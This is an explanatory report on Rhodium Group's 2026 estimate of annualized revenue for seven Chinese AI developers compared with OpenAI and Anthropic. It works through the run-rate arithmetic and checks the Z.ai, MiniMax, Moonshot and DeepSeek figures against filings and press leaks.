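# Rhodium Group's 2026 revenue estimates for Chinese AI companies

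## What Rhodium Group published and how annualized revenue works

In September 2026 Rhodium Group, a US research firm that studies China's economy, estimated that seven Chinese developers of AI models were together earning revenue at a rate of about $10.7 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic, the US companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, were together earning at a rate of about $105 billion a year, roughly ten times as much. Both figures are annualized, meaning they are a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, not revenue booked over a full year. When sales grow quickly, annualized revenue differs widely from the revenue in a company's accounts.

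The revenue estimate is a small part of Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published on September 17, 2026 (the PDF's file name is dated September 10). The paper examines how Chinese companies pay for chips and data centers, and considers revenue as one possible source of funds. Logan Wright, a partner at the firm, and Endeavour Tian, a research analyst, wrote it. Tian's staff profile describes work on datasets and indicators of stress in China's financial system. Rhodium Group's *Autos and Materials Strong, Real Estate Rebounds* lists the firm's clients as governments, companies and institutional investors.

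The report's opening summary gives no revenue figures and describes Chinese firms only as far behind their US peers. The figures for each company became public through press coverage. CNBC reported them on the day the report was published, and International Business Times' *Chinese AI Models Are Winning Users With Lower Prices* (2026) repeated CNBC's numbers. *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), named the seven developers and gave months for some of the figures.

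Three of the seven are large internet companies with AI businesses. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, and its Doubao is China's most-used chatbot, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud company that offers many of its Qwen models as free downloads. Kuaishou runs a short-video app that competes with Douyin. It also owns most of Kling, a video-generation business. *China's Kling AI nears US$3 billion round at US$18 billion valuation* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Kuaishou was preparing to list Kling separately.

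The other four develop models as their main business. Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models in Beijing. MiniMax makes text, voice and video models. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot AI develops Kimi, and its backers include Alibaba and the venture firm HongShan, according to Fortune. DeepSeek started in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder Liang Wenfeng, according to China Money Network.

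| Company | Annualized revenue | Month of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion | July 2026 |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | August 2026 |
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion (some accounts: $1.8 billion) | August 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | $1.0 billion | not given |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | August 2026 |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | not given |
| Kuaishou (Kling) | not given; about $0.4 billion by subtraction | probably March 2026 |
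| **Seven Chinese developers** | **$10.7 billion** | **March to August 2026** |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | July 2026 |
| **Two US developers** | **$105 billion** | |

The months for the two US companies come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI. The post gave the same two figures three weeks before Rhodium did.

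None of the press accounts gives a figure for Kuaishou, but the $10.7 billion total allows a rough guess. The six stated Chinese figures add up to $10.3 billion with Z.ai at $1.6 billion, which leaves about $0.4 billion for Kuaishou. That is close to what its Kling business was earning. *冲刺“全球视频大模型第一股”！每经独家透视可灵AI* (温 and 李, 2026) puts Kling's annualized revenue near $500 million in March and its first-quarter revenue at more than 650 million yuan. Four such quarters would come to about $390 million at Rhodium's exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. With Z.ai at $1.8 billion, the figure China Money Network says the company gave to investors, only $0.2 billion would remain for Kuaishou. That is too little for Kling, so the total probably includes the lower Z.ai figure. The estimate is uncertain because ByteDance's "about $4 billion" is rounded, and the rounding error could be as large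 as the amount left for Kuaishou.

Dividing 10.7 by 105 gives 10.2%, a shade over a tenth.

The $10.7 billion total covers only seven companies, but 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, presents it as the revenue of all Chinese AI models. Tencent and Baidu both develop models, and neither is among the seven. The same essay points out that Tencent also earns money from AI through advertising, which such a chart would not count. Its advertising revenue rose 22% in the second quarter, to 43.6 billion yuan, and the company partly credited AI that improved its ads. The US side is also incomplete, since it leaves out Google and every other American developer.

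### From one month to a year

Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue times twelve. You and Bye call it the run rate, and most of the press calls it ARR, short for annual recurring revenue. That term comes from the software business, where customers subscribe and mostly renew. AI companies use it more loosely. Much of their income comes from developers who send requests to a model through an API and pay by the token, the unit of text in which model use is priced. These customers can switch suppliers the next day, so the revenue may not recur.

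Suppose a company sells $10 million of AI services every month. Its annualized revenue is $120 million, and its accounts for the year also show $120 million. If it instead sells $10 million in January and 20% more each month after that, it sells $35.8 million in August, and its annualized revenue is then $430 million. Its accounts for the first half of the year, which it might publish that same month, would show $99 million. Even if the growth lasts until December, it will book only $396 million for the calendar year, less than its annualized revenue in August.

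The gap depends only on the growth rate. If sales rise by a fixed share $g$ every month, then annualized revenue divided by the revenue of the past twelve months is

$$\frac{12\,(1-v)}{1-v^{12}}, \qquad v=\frac{1}{1+g}.$$

At 5% a month the ratio is about 1.3, at 10% it is 1.6, and at 20% it is 2.25.

Z.ai has grown faster than any of these. By Rhodium's figures, its annualized revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, or about 55% a month. The August figure implies monthly sales of about $133 million, more than the company's total reported revenue for 2025, which was 724 million yuan ($104.8 million) according to Fortune. Z.ai's API business also took in more in August than in the first half of 2026, according to a second Huxiu (虎嗅网) article, *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026).

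OpenAI is growing more slowly from a far larger base, and its run rate is closer to its actual revenue. You and Bye put its run rate above $40 billion in August. 钛媒体's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI forecast revenue of about $36 billion for 2026. Tech Brew reported second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion, which is equivalent to about $27 billion a year. Second-quarter revenue was 18% higher than first-quarter revenue. Another 18% increase would raise the annualized figure to only about $32 billion, so either sales sped up considerably over the summer or the $40 billion includes something the quarterly figure does not.

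Because the companies grow at such different speeds, the choice of measure changes the size of the gap between them. OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025, about $13 billion, was some 124 times Z.ai's, but its annualized revenue for August 2026 was 25 times Z.ai's. Last year's accounts would also have been out of date. As late as the end of 2025, all the Chinese labs had run rates below $1 billion, according to a note by Epoch AI. Annualized figures are also more practical because only two of the seven companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, publish accounts in which AI is the whole business.

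A company's annualized revenue depends on which period is annualized and how much of each sale the company counts as revenue. The second Huxiu article annualized one week of MiniMax's revenue to get more than $800 million. For Z.ai, it got $1.6 billion from August's revenue and $2 billion from the latest week's. Epoch AI's note explains that when a customer buys through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts the full amount.

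Rhodium's total also combines revenue annualized from different dates, as 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), a third Huxiu article, points out. The dates range from March to August, a spread that matters more here than it would in a mature industry. Kling's quarterly revenue rose from more than 650 million yuan in the first quarter to more than 850 million in the second, so a March figure was out of date by summer. The second Huxiu article puts the total for the main Chinese model companies at about $4 billion in December 2025, $6 billion in March 2026 and nearly $13 billion by the start of September. That total may cover a different set of firms, and it relies on weekly figures in places. At $13 billion, it would be about an eighth of the same $105 billion. The mixed dates probably make Rhodium's Chinese total a little low for August, but not nearly enough to change the broad picture.

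### What the report is mainly about

Tian and Wright spend most of their effort on investment. They surveyed 13 Chinese companies of four kinds:

- the internet and cloud companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- Huawei and the telecom operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom
- the model developers Z.ai and MiniMax
- the data center operators GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei

Rhodium Group expects Chinese spending on AI infrastructure to rise 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion) in 2027. It estimates US data center investment in 2026 at around $800 billion, so the Chinese figure is about 17% of the American one. By these estimates, China is closer to the United States in AI spending than in AI developers' revenue.

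A chip shortage has held down spending by Chinese AI companies. Tencent's investment fell during 2025 because it could not get enough chips. Supplies from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and Nvidia have since improved, and Tian and Wright argue that money is now a limit too. The combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. The businesses meant to fund the investment, such as online shopping and advertising, depend on Chinese households, whose spending is slowing.

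Five large US companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) had a similar drop, from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They have covered the shortfall mainly with long-term bonds. Their Chinese counterparts hardly use bonds, even though Tencent and Baidu pay only about 2.6% on long-term yuan bonds, compared with an average of about 4.4% for the five American companies, according to the first Huxiu essay. Rhodium's explanation, according to the essay, is that bank loans require less disclosure than bonds and banks like data centers as collateral. ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion in September from a group of about 30 banks outside mainland China.

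Independent model developers have little collateral for bank loans, so they raise money by selling shares. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, they raised about twenty times as much, 179 billion yuan (roughly $27 billion), including stock market listings and later share sales. Investors have paid high prices for those shares, valuing DeepSeek at 163 times its annualized revenue. Tian and Wright conclude that further expansion probably depends on the stock market, because they expect the state to keep funding chips rather than frontier model developers.

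*China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026), a November 21 article that draws on reporting by The New York Times, reports that China's STAR 50 index of technology shares had fallen 43% since late July. Wright told the Times that limits on financing "will be probably more decisive" in the long run than limits on chips.

Stan also writes that AI revenue covers less than 8% of this year's spending ($10.7 billion divided by $139 billion, or 7.7%). However, the two figures cover different groups of companies. Only Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax are among both the seven developers and the 13 surveyed firms, and they account for about $4.8 billion of the revenue. ByteDance is not on the list of 13, but Tian and Wright name its enlarged spending plan as the biggest contributor to this year's increase, so the spending total of 932 billion yuan seems to include it. If so, companies counted in both figures account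 for about $8.8 billion of the $10.7 billion in revenue.

Even if the lists matched, the percentage would be a poor measure of whether the spending is profitable. Data centers last for years, and much of what Alibaba or China Mobile builds will earn cloud fees or support other services that aren't counted as model revenue. The same calculation for the United States, $105 billion divided by $800 billion, gives 13%. It has the same problem because Microsoft, Amazon and Google build much of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic rent.

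## Z.ai and MiniMax: figures that can be checked against company filings

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026, becoming the first developers of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) to go public anywhere, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Companies that list there must publish a prospectus first and accounts twice a year afterwards. Readers can therefore check these two companies' annualized revenue against published figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026, which they can't do for Moonshot or DeepSeek.

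Managers gave the annualized figures less formally, on calls with investors in late August after releasing the half-year results. The business review in MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) contains no annualized figure, and even the half-year accounts are unaudited.

### Who gave Z.ai's figures, and when

Z.ai's management gave the $1.6 billion ARR figure for August on its August 31 results call and said it was up 60% from $1 billion in early July, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). Rhodium Group used the same August figure.

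On July 17, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr reported that Z.ai's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, citing several unnamed sources, in *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026). Z.ai had not replied to its questions, but management gave the same figure six weeks later. 36Kr's sources also said that annualized revenue had grown 15-fold since January, which implies a January level of about $67 million, close to Rhodium's $74 million. One investor told 36Kr that they had expected $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion only by the end of 2026, according to the English version, Cheng's *China’s Z.ai reaches USD 1 billion in ARR after 15-fold growth* (2026). 36Kr calculated that Z.ai grew from $100 million to $1 billion in five months, compared with 15 months for Anthropic.

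The origin of the $1.8 billion figure is less clear. China Money Network says the company gave it to investors. Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* (2026) reports that Epoch AI also used it in a count dated September 2026, but its summary doesn't name the original speaker. The company may have given the figure at an investor conference on September 16, although Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026) reports only a year-end target from that event. The two figures probably don't conflict, since they look like measurements of the same fast-growing business taken a few weeks apart.

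A figure for March comes from China AI Map's *Revenue & ARR* (2026), a website that tracks Chinese AI developers. It completes the series:

| Date | Z.ai's annualized revenue | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $74 million | Rhodium Group |
| March 2026 | about $250 million, API sales only | Z.ai, according to China AI Map |
| Early July 2026 | $1.0 billion | unnamed sources, then management |
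| August 2026 | $1.6 billion | management, on August 31 |
| September 2026 | about $1.8 billion | reportedly Z.ai, to investors |
| End of 2026 | $3.0 billion (target) | management, on September 16 |

The March entry raises the question of whether the whole series covers only Z.ai's API business, because the company also earns money by installing models on customers' own machines. China AI Map notes that in the spring Z.ai disclosed an annualized figure only for its API business. January's $74 million probably has the same scope. In the second half of 2025 the whole company earned about 533 million yuan, a rate of roughly $150 million a year, and there is no obvious reason for that to halve in January, though installation projects may bunch at the end of the year. The API business alone earned about 161 million yuan in those six months, or some $47 million a year, and $74 million would be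 a plausible increase from that.

By August, including or excluding installations changed a figure of $1.6 billion by only about 2%. Installations brought in 129 million yuan in the first half of 2026, equivalent to $38 million a year.

### What a few days of growth are worth

At the 55% a month that Rhodium's figures imply, Z.ai's revenue doubles roughly every seven weeks. When revenue grows at a monthly rate $g$, the number of months it takes to rise from $A$ to $B$ is

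$$t=\frac{\ln(B/A)}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

With $A$ at $1.6 billion, $B$ at $1.8 billion and $g$ at 0.55, $t$ is 0.27 months, or about eight days. Two analysts with accurate data could therefore differ by $200 million if their estimates were dated about a week apart.

Growth had slowed by August, so eight days is probably too short for the rise from $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion. A 60% rise in a little under two months is at least 26% a month, and at 26% reaching $1.8 billion would take about 15 days. Z.ai needs to grow only about 17% a month to get from $1.6 billion in August to its December target of $3 billion, and at that rate reaching $1.8 billion would take 23 days. Counting from mid-August, all three rates put the $1.8 billion between late August and early September.

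An annualized figure also depends on which days of the month it is based on. The last week of August falls about 12 days after the middle of the month. If a company's sales grow 55% a month and its August sales annualize to $1.6 billion, annualizing only that last week would give about $1.9 billion. That is close to the $2 billion that one of the Huxiu articles got from Z.ai's latest week.

The choice of date matters far less for OpenAI. Its revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters, and at that pace eight days of growth add about 1.5%, compared with 12% for Z.ai. If Rhodium had used early July instead of August for Z.ai, its total for the seven Chinese companies would have been $10.1 billion instead of $10.7 billion.

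### From installed models to cloud sales

Two sources disagree about Z.ai's 2025 revenue, and this needs to be resolved before the annualized figures can be compared with the accounts. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, puts the revenue at $106 million. Huxiu's *大模型的钱都被谁赚走了？* (2026) puts it at 1.486 billion yuan, or more than $200 million.

The lower figure is right. Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026), which uses Z.ai's legal name, gives revenue of 724.3 million yuan, up 131.9%. That growth rate is consistent with the 312 million yuan reported for 2024 in the prospectus, and the 2025 revenue converts to $105 million or $106 million, depending on the exchange rate. The Huxiu figure of 1.486 billion yuan is also implausible given Z.ai's other results. Z.ai earned 191 million yuan in the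 first half of 2025, which would leave 1.295 billion for the second half. Revenue would then have fallen by about a quarter, to 954 million yuan in early 2026, while demand for Z.ai's models was surging.

The same article attributes 1.095 billion yuan, or 73.7%, to installations on customers' machines. The percentage is correct, but the amount is not. Caixin reports the same share of 2025 revenue and puts the amount at 534 million yuan. Both of Huxiu's amounts are about 2.05 times too large, which looks like a copying or conversion error rather than a different definition of revenue.

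Those installations, which the company calls on-premises deployment, were its main business until this year. Z.ai licenses a model to customers who cannot send data to an outside cloud, installs it on their hardware and charges for the technical work. These customers are mostly state-owned enterprises, banks and government bodies. In 2025, Z.ai worked with Hangzhou's city investment group on models for public transport, flood control and the upkeep of roads and bridges, according to Zhang.

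| Period | On-premises revenue | Cloud and API revenue | On-premises share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 162 million yuan | 29 million yuan | 84.8% |
| Full year 2025 | 534 million yuan | 190 million yuan | 73.7% |
| First half of 2026 | 129 million yuan | 825 million yuan | 13.5% |

On-premises sales fell 20.5% from a year earlier, but their share collapsed mainly because cloud sales grew to 28 times their earlier level. China Innovation Watch reported that co-founder Zhang Peng was aiming, around the time of the listing, to bring the API business to half of revenue. The API business passed that mark within six months. Z.ai was also deliberately cutting back on installations. Zhang writes that the company explained in its half-year report that the costs of delivering and maintaining these projects are hard to reduce, which limits the gains from taking on more of them.

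Annualizing Z.ai's revenue is reasonable only because the mix has shifted toward cloud customers. An installation brings in one large payment, perhaps followed by a smaller maintenance fee, so multiplying a month with two big installations by twelve would give an investor almost no idea of annual revenue. Cloud customers use models every day, so their spending in August is at least a fair guide to their spending in September.

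Z.ai's Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, is the part of its business closest to recurring revenue. Osawa points out in *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half* that "open platform and API revenue" combines ordinary API sales with other services such as coding. The 825 million yuan therefore includes both subscriptions and pay-as-you-go use, which is less certain to recur.

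A newer product, CoWork, partly reverses Z.ai's move away from large customers. It puts Z.ai's models into a company's workflows as agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Z.ai told investors in September that CoWork orders had passed 1 billion yuan ($149 million) since August, mostly for cybersecurity. That is more than Z.ai's total revenue in the first half. But orders become revenue only as Z.ai delivers the work, and such orders may be as irregular as the old installations.

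### Whether Z.ai's first half fits the August figure

Z.ai reported revenue of 953.9 million yuan for the first half of 2026, which Mo and Baptista (2026), in *Zhipu AI first-half revenue grows 400%*, convert to $142 million. Doubling that gives an annual rate of $284 million. The August figure is 5.6 times that rate, a gap that looks plausible when revenue is worked out month by month.

January's annualized revenue of $74 million works out to $6.2 million a month. If monthly revenue then grew 55% every month, it would reach about $55 million in June and total $145 million over the six months, close to the reported $142 million. July's annualized revenue would be $1.03 billion, close to the $1 billion given by 36Kr and later by management. The January, six-month and July figures come from separate disclosures, and they would be unlikely to fit one growth curve this closely if any of them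 were badly wrong.

The January figure probably covers only the API business, in which case the fit is a little worse. First-half API revenue was 825 million yuan ($123 million), and steady growth would have to be about 63% a month to fit both that total and the August figure. That rate is believable given the growth in usage. According to Huxiu, customers' token use on Z.ai's platform had grown to more than 40 times its start-of-year level by August 31, or by roughly 59% a month.

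Revenue rose less than usage did, even though Z.ai had doubled its average API price by the end of June. Forty times the tokens at twice the price would mean 80 times the revenue, but the annualized figures show about 22 times. The gap may be partly due to subscribers who pay a flat fee regardless of usage, and partly to the cheaper models Z.ai released over the summer. The token figures support the direction and speed of growth but cannot confirm the dollar amount.

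The annualized figure of $250 million for March fits poorly with steady growth. The steady curve gives an annualized rate of $178 million for March as a whole and about $220 million on its last day. If Z.ai did average $250 million that month, its API business earned about $38 million in the first quarter. That leaves $85 million for the second, or $28 million a month. Sales would have barely grown from March's $21 million and then jumped to $83 million a month by early July.

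Z.ai's revenue could well have stalled in the spring, when the company was short of chips, and surged in the summer. After Z.ai released its GLM-5 model in February, demand nearly exhausted its computing power, and it suspended sales of the Coding Plan for a time, Yicai Global reports. GLM-5.2, which had strong results in coding, followed in June. Alternatively, the March figure may just annualize a few good days. The half-year accounts can't show which explanation is right, but neither casts much doubt on the August figure.

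On September 16, Z.ai's management told investors it had raised its target for annualized revenue at the end of 2026 from $2.4 billion to $3 billion. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends*, attributes the 25% increase to new financing, which eased the shortage of computing power. The same day, the company completed a sale of HK$15.7 billion ($2 billion) of new shares, after selling HK$31.4 billion worth in July. A company that needs to sell shares this often has an interest in announcing fast growth. That is a good reason to wait for its accounts, though it isn't evidence that the numbers are false.

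If Z.ai meets the target by growing steadily from August, it will sell about $250 million of services in December and book roughly $1.2 billion for all of 2026. A much lower total in the annual results, which the company published on March 31 last time, would mean the summer figures were inflated or growth stalled in the autumn.

Besides selling from its own servers, Z.ai has signed agreements with several large cloud companies, in China and abroad, that will run its models and share the revenue. It expected to begin recording that income in October. Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, that month, according to Zhang. Nobody has published how the revenue is split. If Z.ai books customers' full payments, as Anthropic does, instead of only its own share, its figures from October onward may not be comparable with August's.

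### MiniMax: from $53 million to $800 million

Unlike Z.ai, MiniMax started out selling mainly to consumers. In the first nine months of 2025, consumer products brought in 71% of its $53.4 million in revenue, and selling model access to businesses and developers brought in the other 29%. Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, accounted for 35% of total revenue, and the video generator Hailuo for 33%.

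MiniMax's accounts allow a finer breakdown than Z.ai's because the company also disclosed that its second-quarter revenue was 81.8% higher than its first-quarter revenue. Combined with the half-year total of $116.6 million, that percentage gives the revenue for each quarter.

| Period | Revenue | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $53.4 million | $71 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $25.6 million | $102 million |
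| First quarter of 2026 | $41.4 million | $165 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $75.2 million | $301 million |
| August 2026 | not published | more than $800 million |

The early annualized figure for MiniMax is consistent with the company's accounts. Its annualized revenue was above $150 million by early March, according to China AI Map, and the accounts for that quarter later showed an annualized rate of $165 million. Rhodium's growth figure is also consistent with them. 凤凰网 reports an increase of about four times between January and August, which in Chinese usage means that the August figure is about five times January's, so January's was around $160 million.

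*MiniMax8月年度经常性收入超53亿元* (Liu 2026) reports that Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder and chief executive, gave the $800 million figure for August on the results call on the evening of August 26. August still had five days to run, so the figure can't be the full month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It must be based on part of August or some recent stretch of days. This fits the Huxiu article that reached the same number by annualizing a single week.

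An annual rate of $800 million is $67 million a month. Revenue averaged $25 million a month in the second quarter, so it had to grow to 2.7 times that level in about three months, or by 39% a month. Between the first and second quarters, it had grown by about 22% a month. If that slower pace lasted through June, June's revenue was about $30 million, and revenue then had to grow by almost 50% a month in July and August to reach $67 million.

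Growth that fast is possible, since Z.ai sustained it for longer and MiniMax had new products to sell. MiniMax released M3, a language model for coding and agents, in June, and H3, a video model, a little over three weeks before the call. Use of its models in July was 20 times the January level, according to Caijing's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026).

The usage figure is weaker support than it looks. Revenue in August was only about five times January's, so MiniMax was earning at most around a quarter as much per token as at the start of the year. The $800 million figure is also probably based on days during the launch of H3, when curiosity would have temporarily raised sales. It is plausible, but it deserves a wider margin of error than Z.ai's August figure, which is close to a curve that Z.ai's accounts also support. MiniMax's figure requires revenue to have accelerated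 sharply after its accounts end, and the evidence for that is a few weeks of data.

Most of the increase has to come from businesses and developers. Caijing reports that they account for about 80% of the August figure (about $640 million) and consumers for about 20% (about $160 million).

| | First half of 2026, revenue | As an annual rate | August 2026, annualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Platform and enterprise services | $73.9 million (63.4%) | $148 million | about $640 million |
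| Consumer products | $42.6 million (36.6%) | $85 million | about $160 million |

The line between the two groups is less clear than the table suggests. MiniMax credits the growth of its Open Platform partly to "paying individual users" and to its Token Plan, so the business side includes people who pay for themselves, and it covers more than API calls. The company counts more than 2 million enterprise customers and developers, ten times as many as at the end of 2025, and many of them must be very small.

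Consumer revenue would have to be nearly double its first-half rate, although it had previously taken a full year to double. H3 could explain some of the jump if it brought new subscribers to Hailuo. Consumer revenue also includes advertising as well as subscriptions, and Zhang writes that ads in Talkie produced 20.9% of MiniMax's total revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax for $75 million in September 2025, alleging that Hailuo generates copies of their characters and films. A defeat could reduce MiniMax's sales abroad, which made up 60.8% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

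## Moonshot and DeepSeek: figures from press reports and fundraising

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek make up about 14% of Rhodium Group's Chinese total, with annualized revenue of $1 billion and $500 million respectively. Both were private and had published no accounts when Rhodium wrote. Their figures come mostly from unnamed people who told reporters what the companies had earned or what they had told investors.

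### How private companies' revenue reaches the press

A company raising money shows investors its recent sales. Some of those investors, or the deal's bankers and advisers, pass the figures to journalists, and other outlets and research firms repeat them. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars, is a typical case. It reported that Moonshot had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of US$35 billion, citing people who asked not to be named because the information was private. A Moonshot spokesperson did not reply to a request for comment.

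Revenue figures from fundraising probably tend to be high when they first appear. The company chooses when to release a figure and which days to annualize, and sales are higher in the weeks after a successful model release than in the weeks before. Inventing sales would be riskier than choosing a favorable period, because investors who put in hundreds of millions of dollars can usually inspect the books.

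The same figures soon become too low if the company grows. Moonshot's annualized revenue was $300 million in mid-June, and 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* still had that number in its headline on September 4. Moonshot later said that its revenue had more than tripled by that date.

Leaks from people who have seen a company's accounts can be less flattering. DeepSeek's net loss became public that way. The bias in a leak is hard to correct for without knowing the source, because an existing shareholder gains from a high valuation, while an investor still negotiating a price would prefer a low one.

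Analysts' estimates often don't independently confirm press reports. Sacra, which estimates private companies' revenue, puts DeepSeek's at $450 million in July 2026, exactly the midpoint of the range that the technology news site The Information reported that month. If the leaked range was wrong, Sacra's estimate is probably wrong too.

### Moonshot's path to $1 billion

Moonshot's annualized revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, after it released its Kimi K2.5 model in January. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) links demand for Kimi partly to OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in China and brought customers to the Kimi API.

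Sources differ slightly on when Moonshot's revenue passed $200 million. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026) gives April, while a Shanghai Securities News item carried in 华尔街见闻's *ARR破3亿美元 月之暗面估值增至315亿美元* gives May. April is more likely because CnTechPost published the figure on May 6. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) attributes the figure to a statement from Moonshot's financial adviser.

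The June figure also came from a funding round. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) cites a person at an institution close to the company, who said Moonshot had disclosed the figure in talks with investors.

The $1 billion figure seems to have first appeared in a September Bloomberg report, which 杨 (2026) summarized on September 12 in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Moonshot had recently told investors its annualized revenue passed $1 billion in August. Rhodium published its report on September 17, but the PDF is dated September 10, so Rhodium either added the figure late or got it from another source.

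| Month | Annualized revenue | Where the figure came from | Valuation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | over $100 million | press report during a $1 billion round | $18 billion |
| April 2026 | over $200 million | Moonshot's financial adviser | over $20 billion |
| June 2026 | over $300 million | talks with investors | $31.5 billion |
| August 2026 | over $1 billion | talks with investors | $50 billion |

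All of these figures became public while Moonshot was raising money or about to close a round. Each is a threshold the company had just passed, so the table can't show how revenue moved between them or whether it ever fell back.

### What Kimi K3 did to Moonshot's revenue

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 17 and made its weights available for download on July 27. The $1 billion figure is therefore from the first full month after the release. Annualized revenue had tripled between early March and mid-June, growing about 37% a month. At that pace it would have reached about $560 million by mid-August. Reaching $1 billion by then required growth of 83% a month, or 62% if Moonshot reached it only at the end of August.

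A jump of that size is believable. K3 came close to the best American models, and its price of $15 per million output tokens was more than three times what Z.ai charged for GLM-5.2. Moonshot had more demand than it could serve, so on July 19 it stopped taking new subscribers to keep enough computing power for existing customers.

Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, wrote on social media on July 18, a day after K3 came out, that annualized revenue from businesses had multiplied since the release, according to 华尔街见闻's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, an article by the Chinese business publication LatePost. This claim deserves less weight than August's figure because it can only rest on a day or so of sales, scaled up to a year, and many of those customers may have just been trying the model. August's figure covers a longer period, although nobody has reported whether Moonshot used the whole month.

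李 reports that the API brought in more than 70% of Moonshot's total revenue in June. That would be more than $210 million of the $300 million, with less than $90 million from subscriptions and everything else.

A research note summarized in 中财网's *月之暗面K3发布ARR暴增至3亿美元 商业化加速兑现* (2026) also gives a figure of about 70%, but as the API's share of revenue from businesses, which would make its share of total revenue smaller. 李's version is probably right, since it was reported alongside what Moonshot had disclosed to investors, and the note may have misstated the same number.

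No source splits the $1 billion between subscriptions and the API for Moonshot's hosted models, though Bloomberg's sources credited both. The pause in new subscriptions suggests that the API contributed most of July's growth, but Moonshot may have made up the lost subscriptions in August. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* reports that foreign revenue overtook Chinese revenue in February and that more than 70% of new users came from outside China after K3's release.

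Moonshot's accounts, when published, will show sales of far less than $1 billion. Filling in the months between the reported figures gives sales of roughly $200 million from March through August, with more than a third of that in August. LatePost reported in early September that Moonshot had confidentially filed for a Hong Kong listing. The company declined to comment. A public prospectus would allow the same check that is possible for Z.ai and MiniMax.

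Moonshot is aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. That requires growth of about 17% a month from mid-August, well below its pace in the spring.

### Where DeepSeek's $500 million came from

The Information reported on July 14 that DeepSeek's annualized revenue had recently reached "between $400 million and $500 million". It cited three people with knowledge of the matter, who said the money came from API sales. DeepSeek was then trying to raise 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its second round of outside funding and planning a stock market listing in Shanghai.

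The $500 million in the coverage of Rhodium's report is the top of that range. Rhodium itself may have used the middle, since its multiple of 163 times revenue implies revenue of about $450 million at DeepSeek's reported valuation of $74 billion. The multiple also fits $500 million if Rhodium added the new money to the valuation.

Six weeks later, The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reported actual revenue of about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) for January through July 2026, citing two people with knowledge of DeepSeek's financial data. The net loss of 715 million yuan that Huxiu cited in October also comes from this report. Huxiu credits The Information for its DeepSeek figures and mentions no prospectus or other listing document. 金融界's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) notes that DeepSeek had not confirmed the figures.

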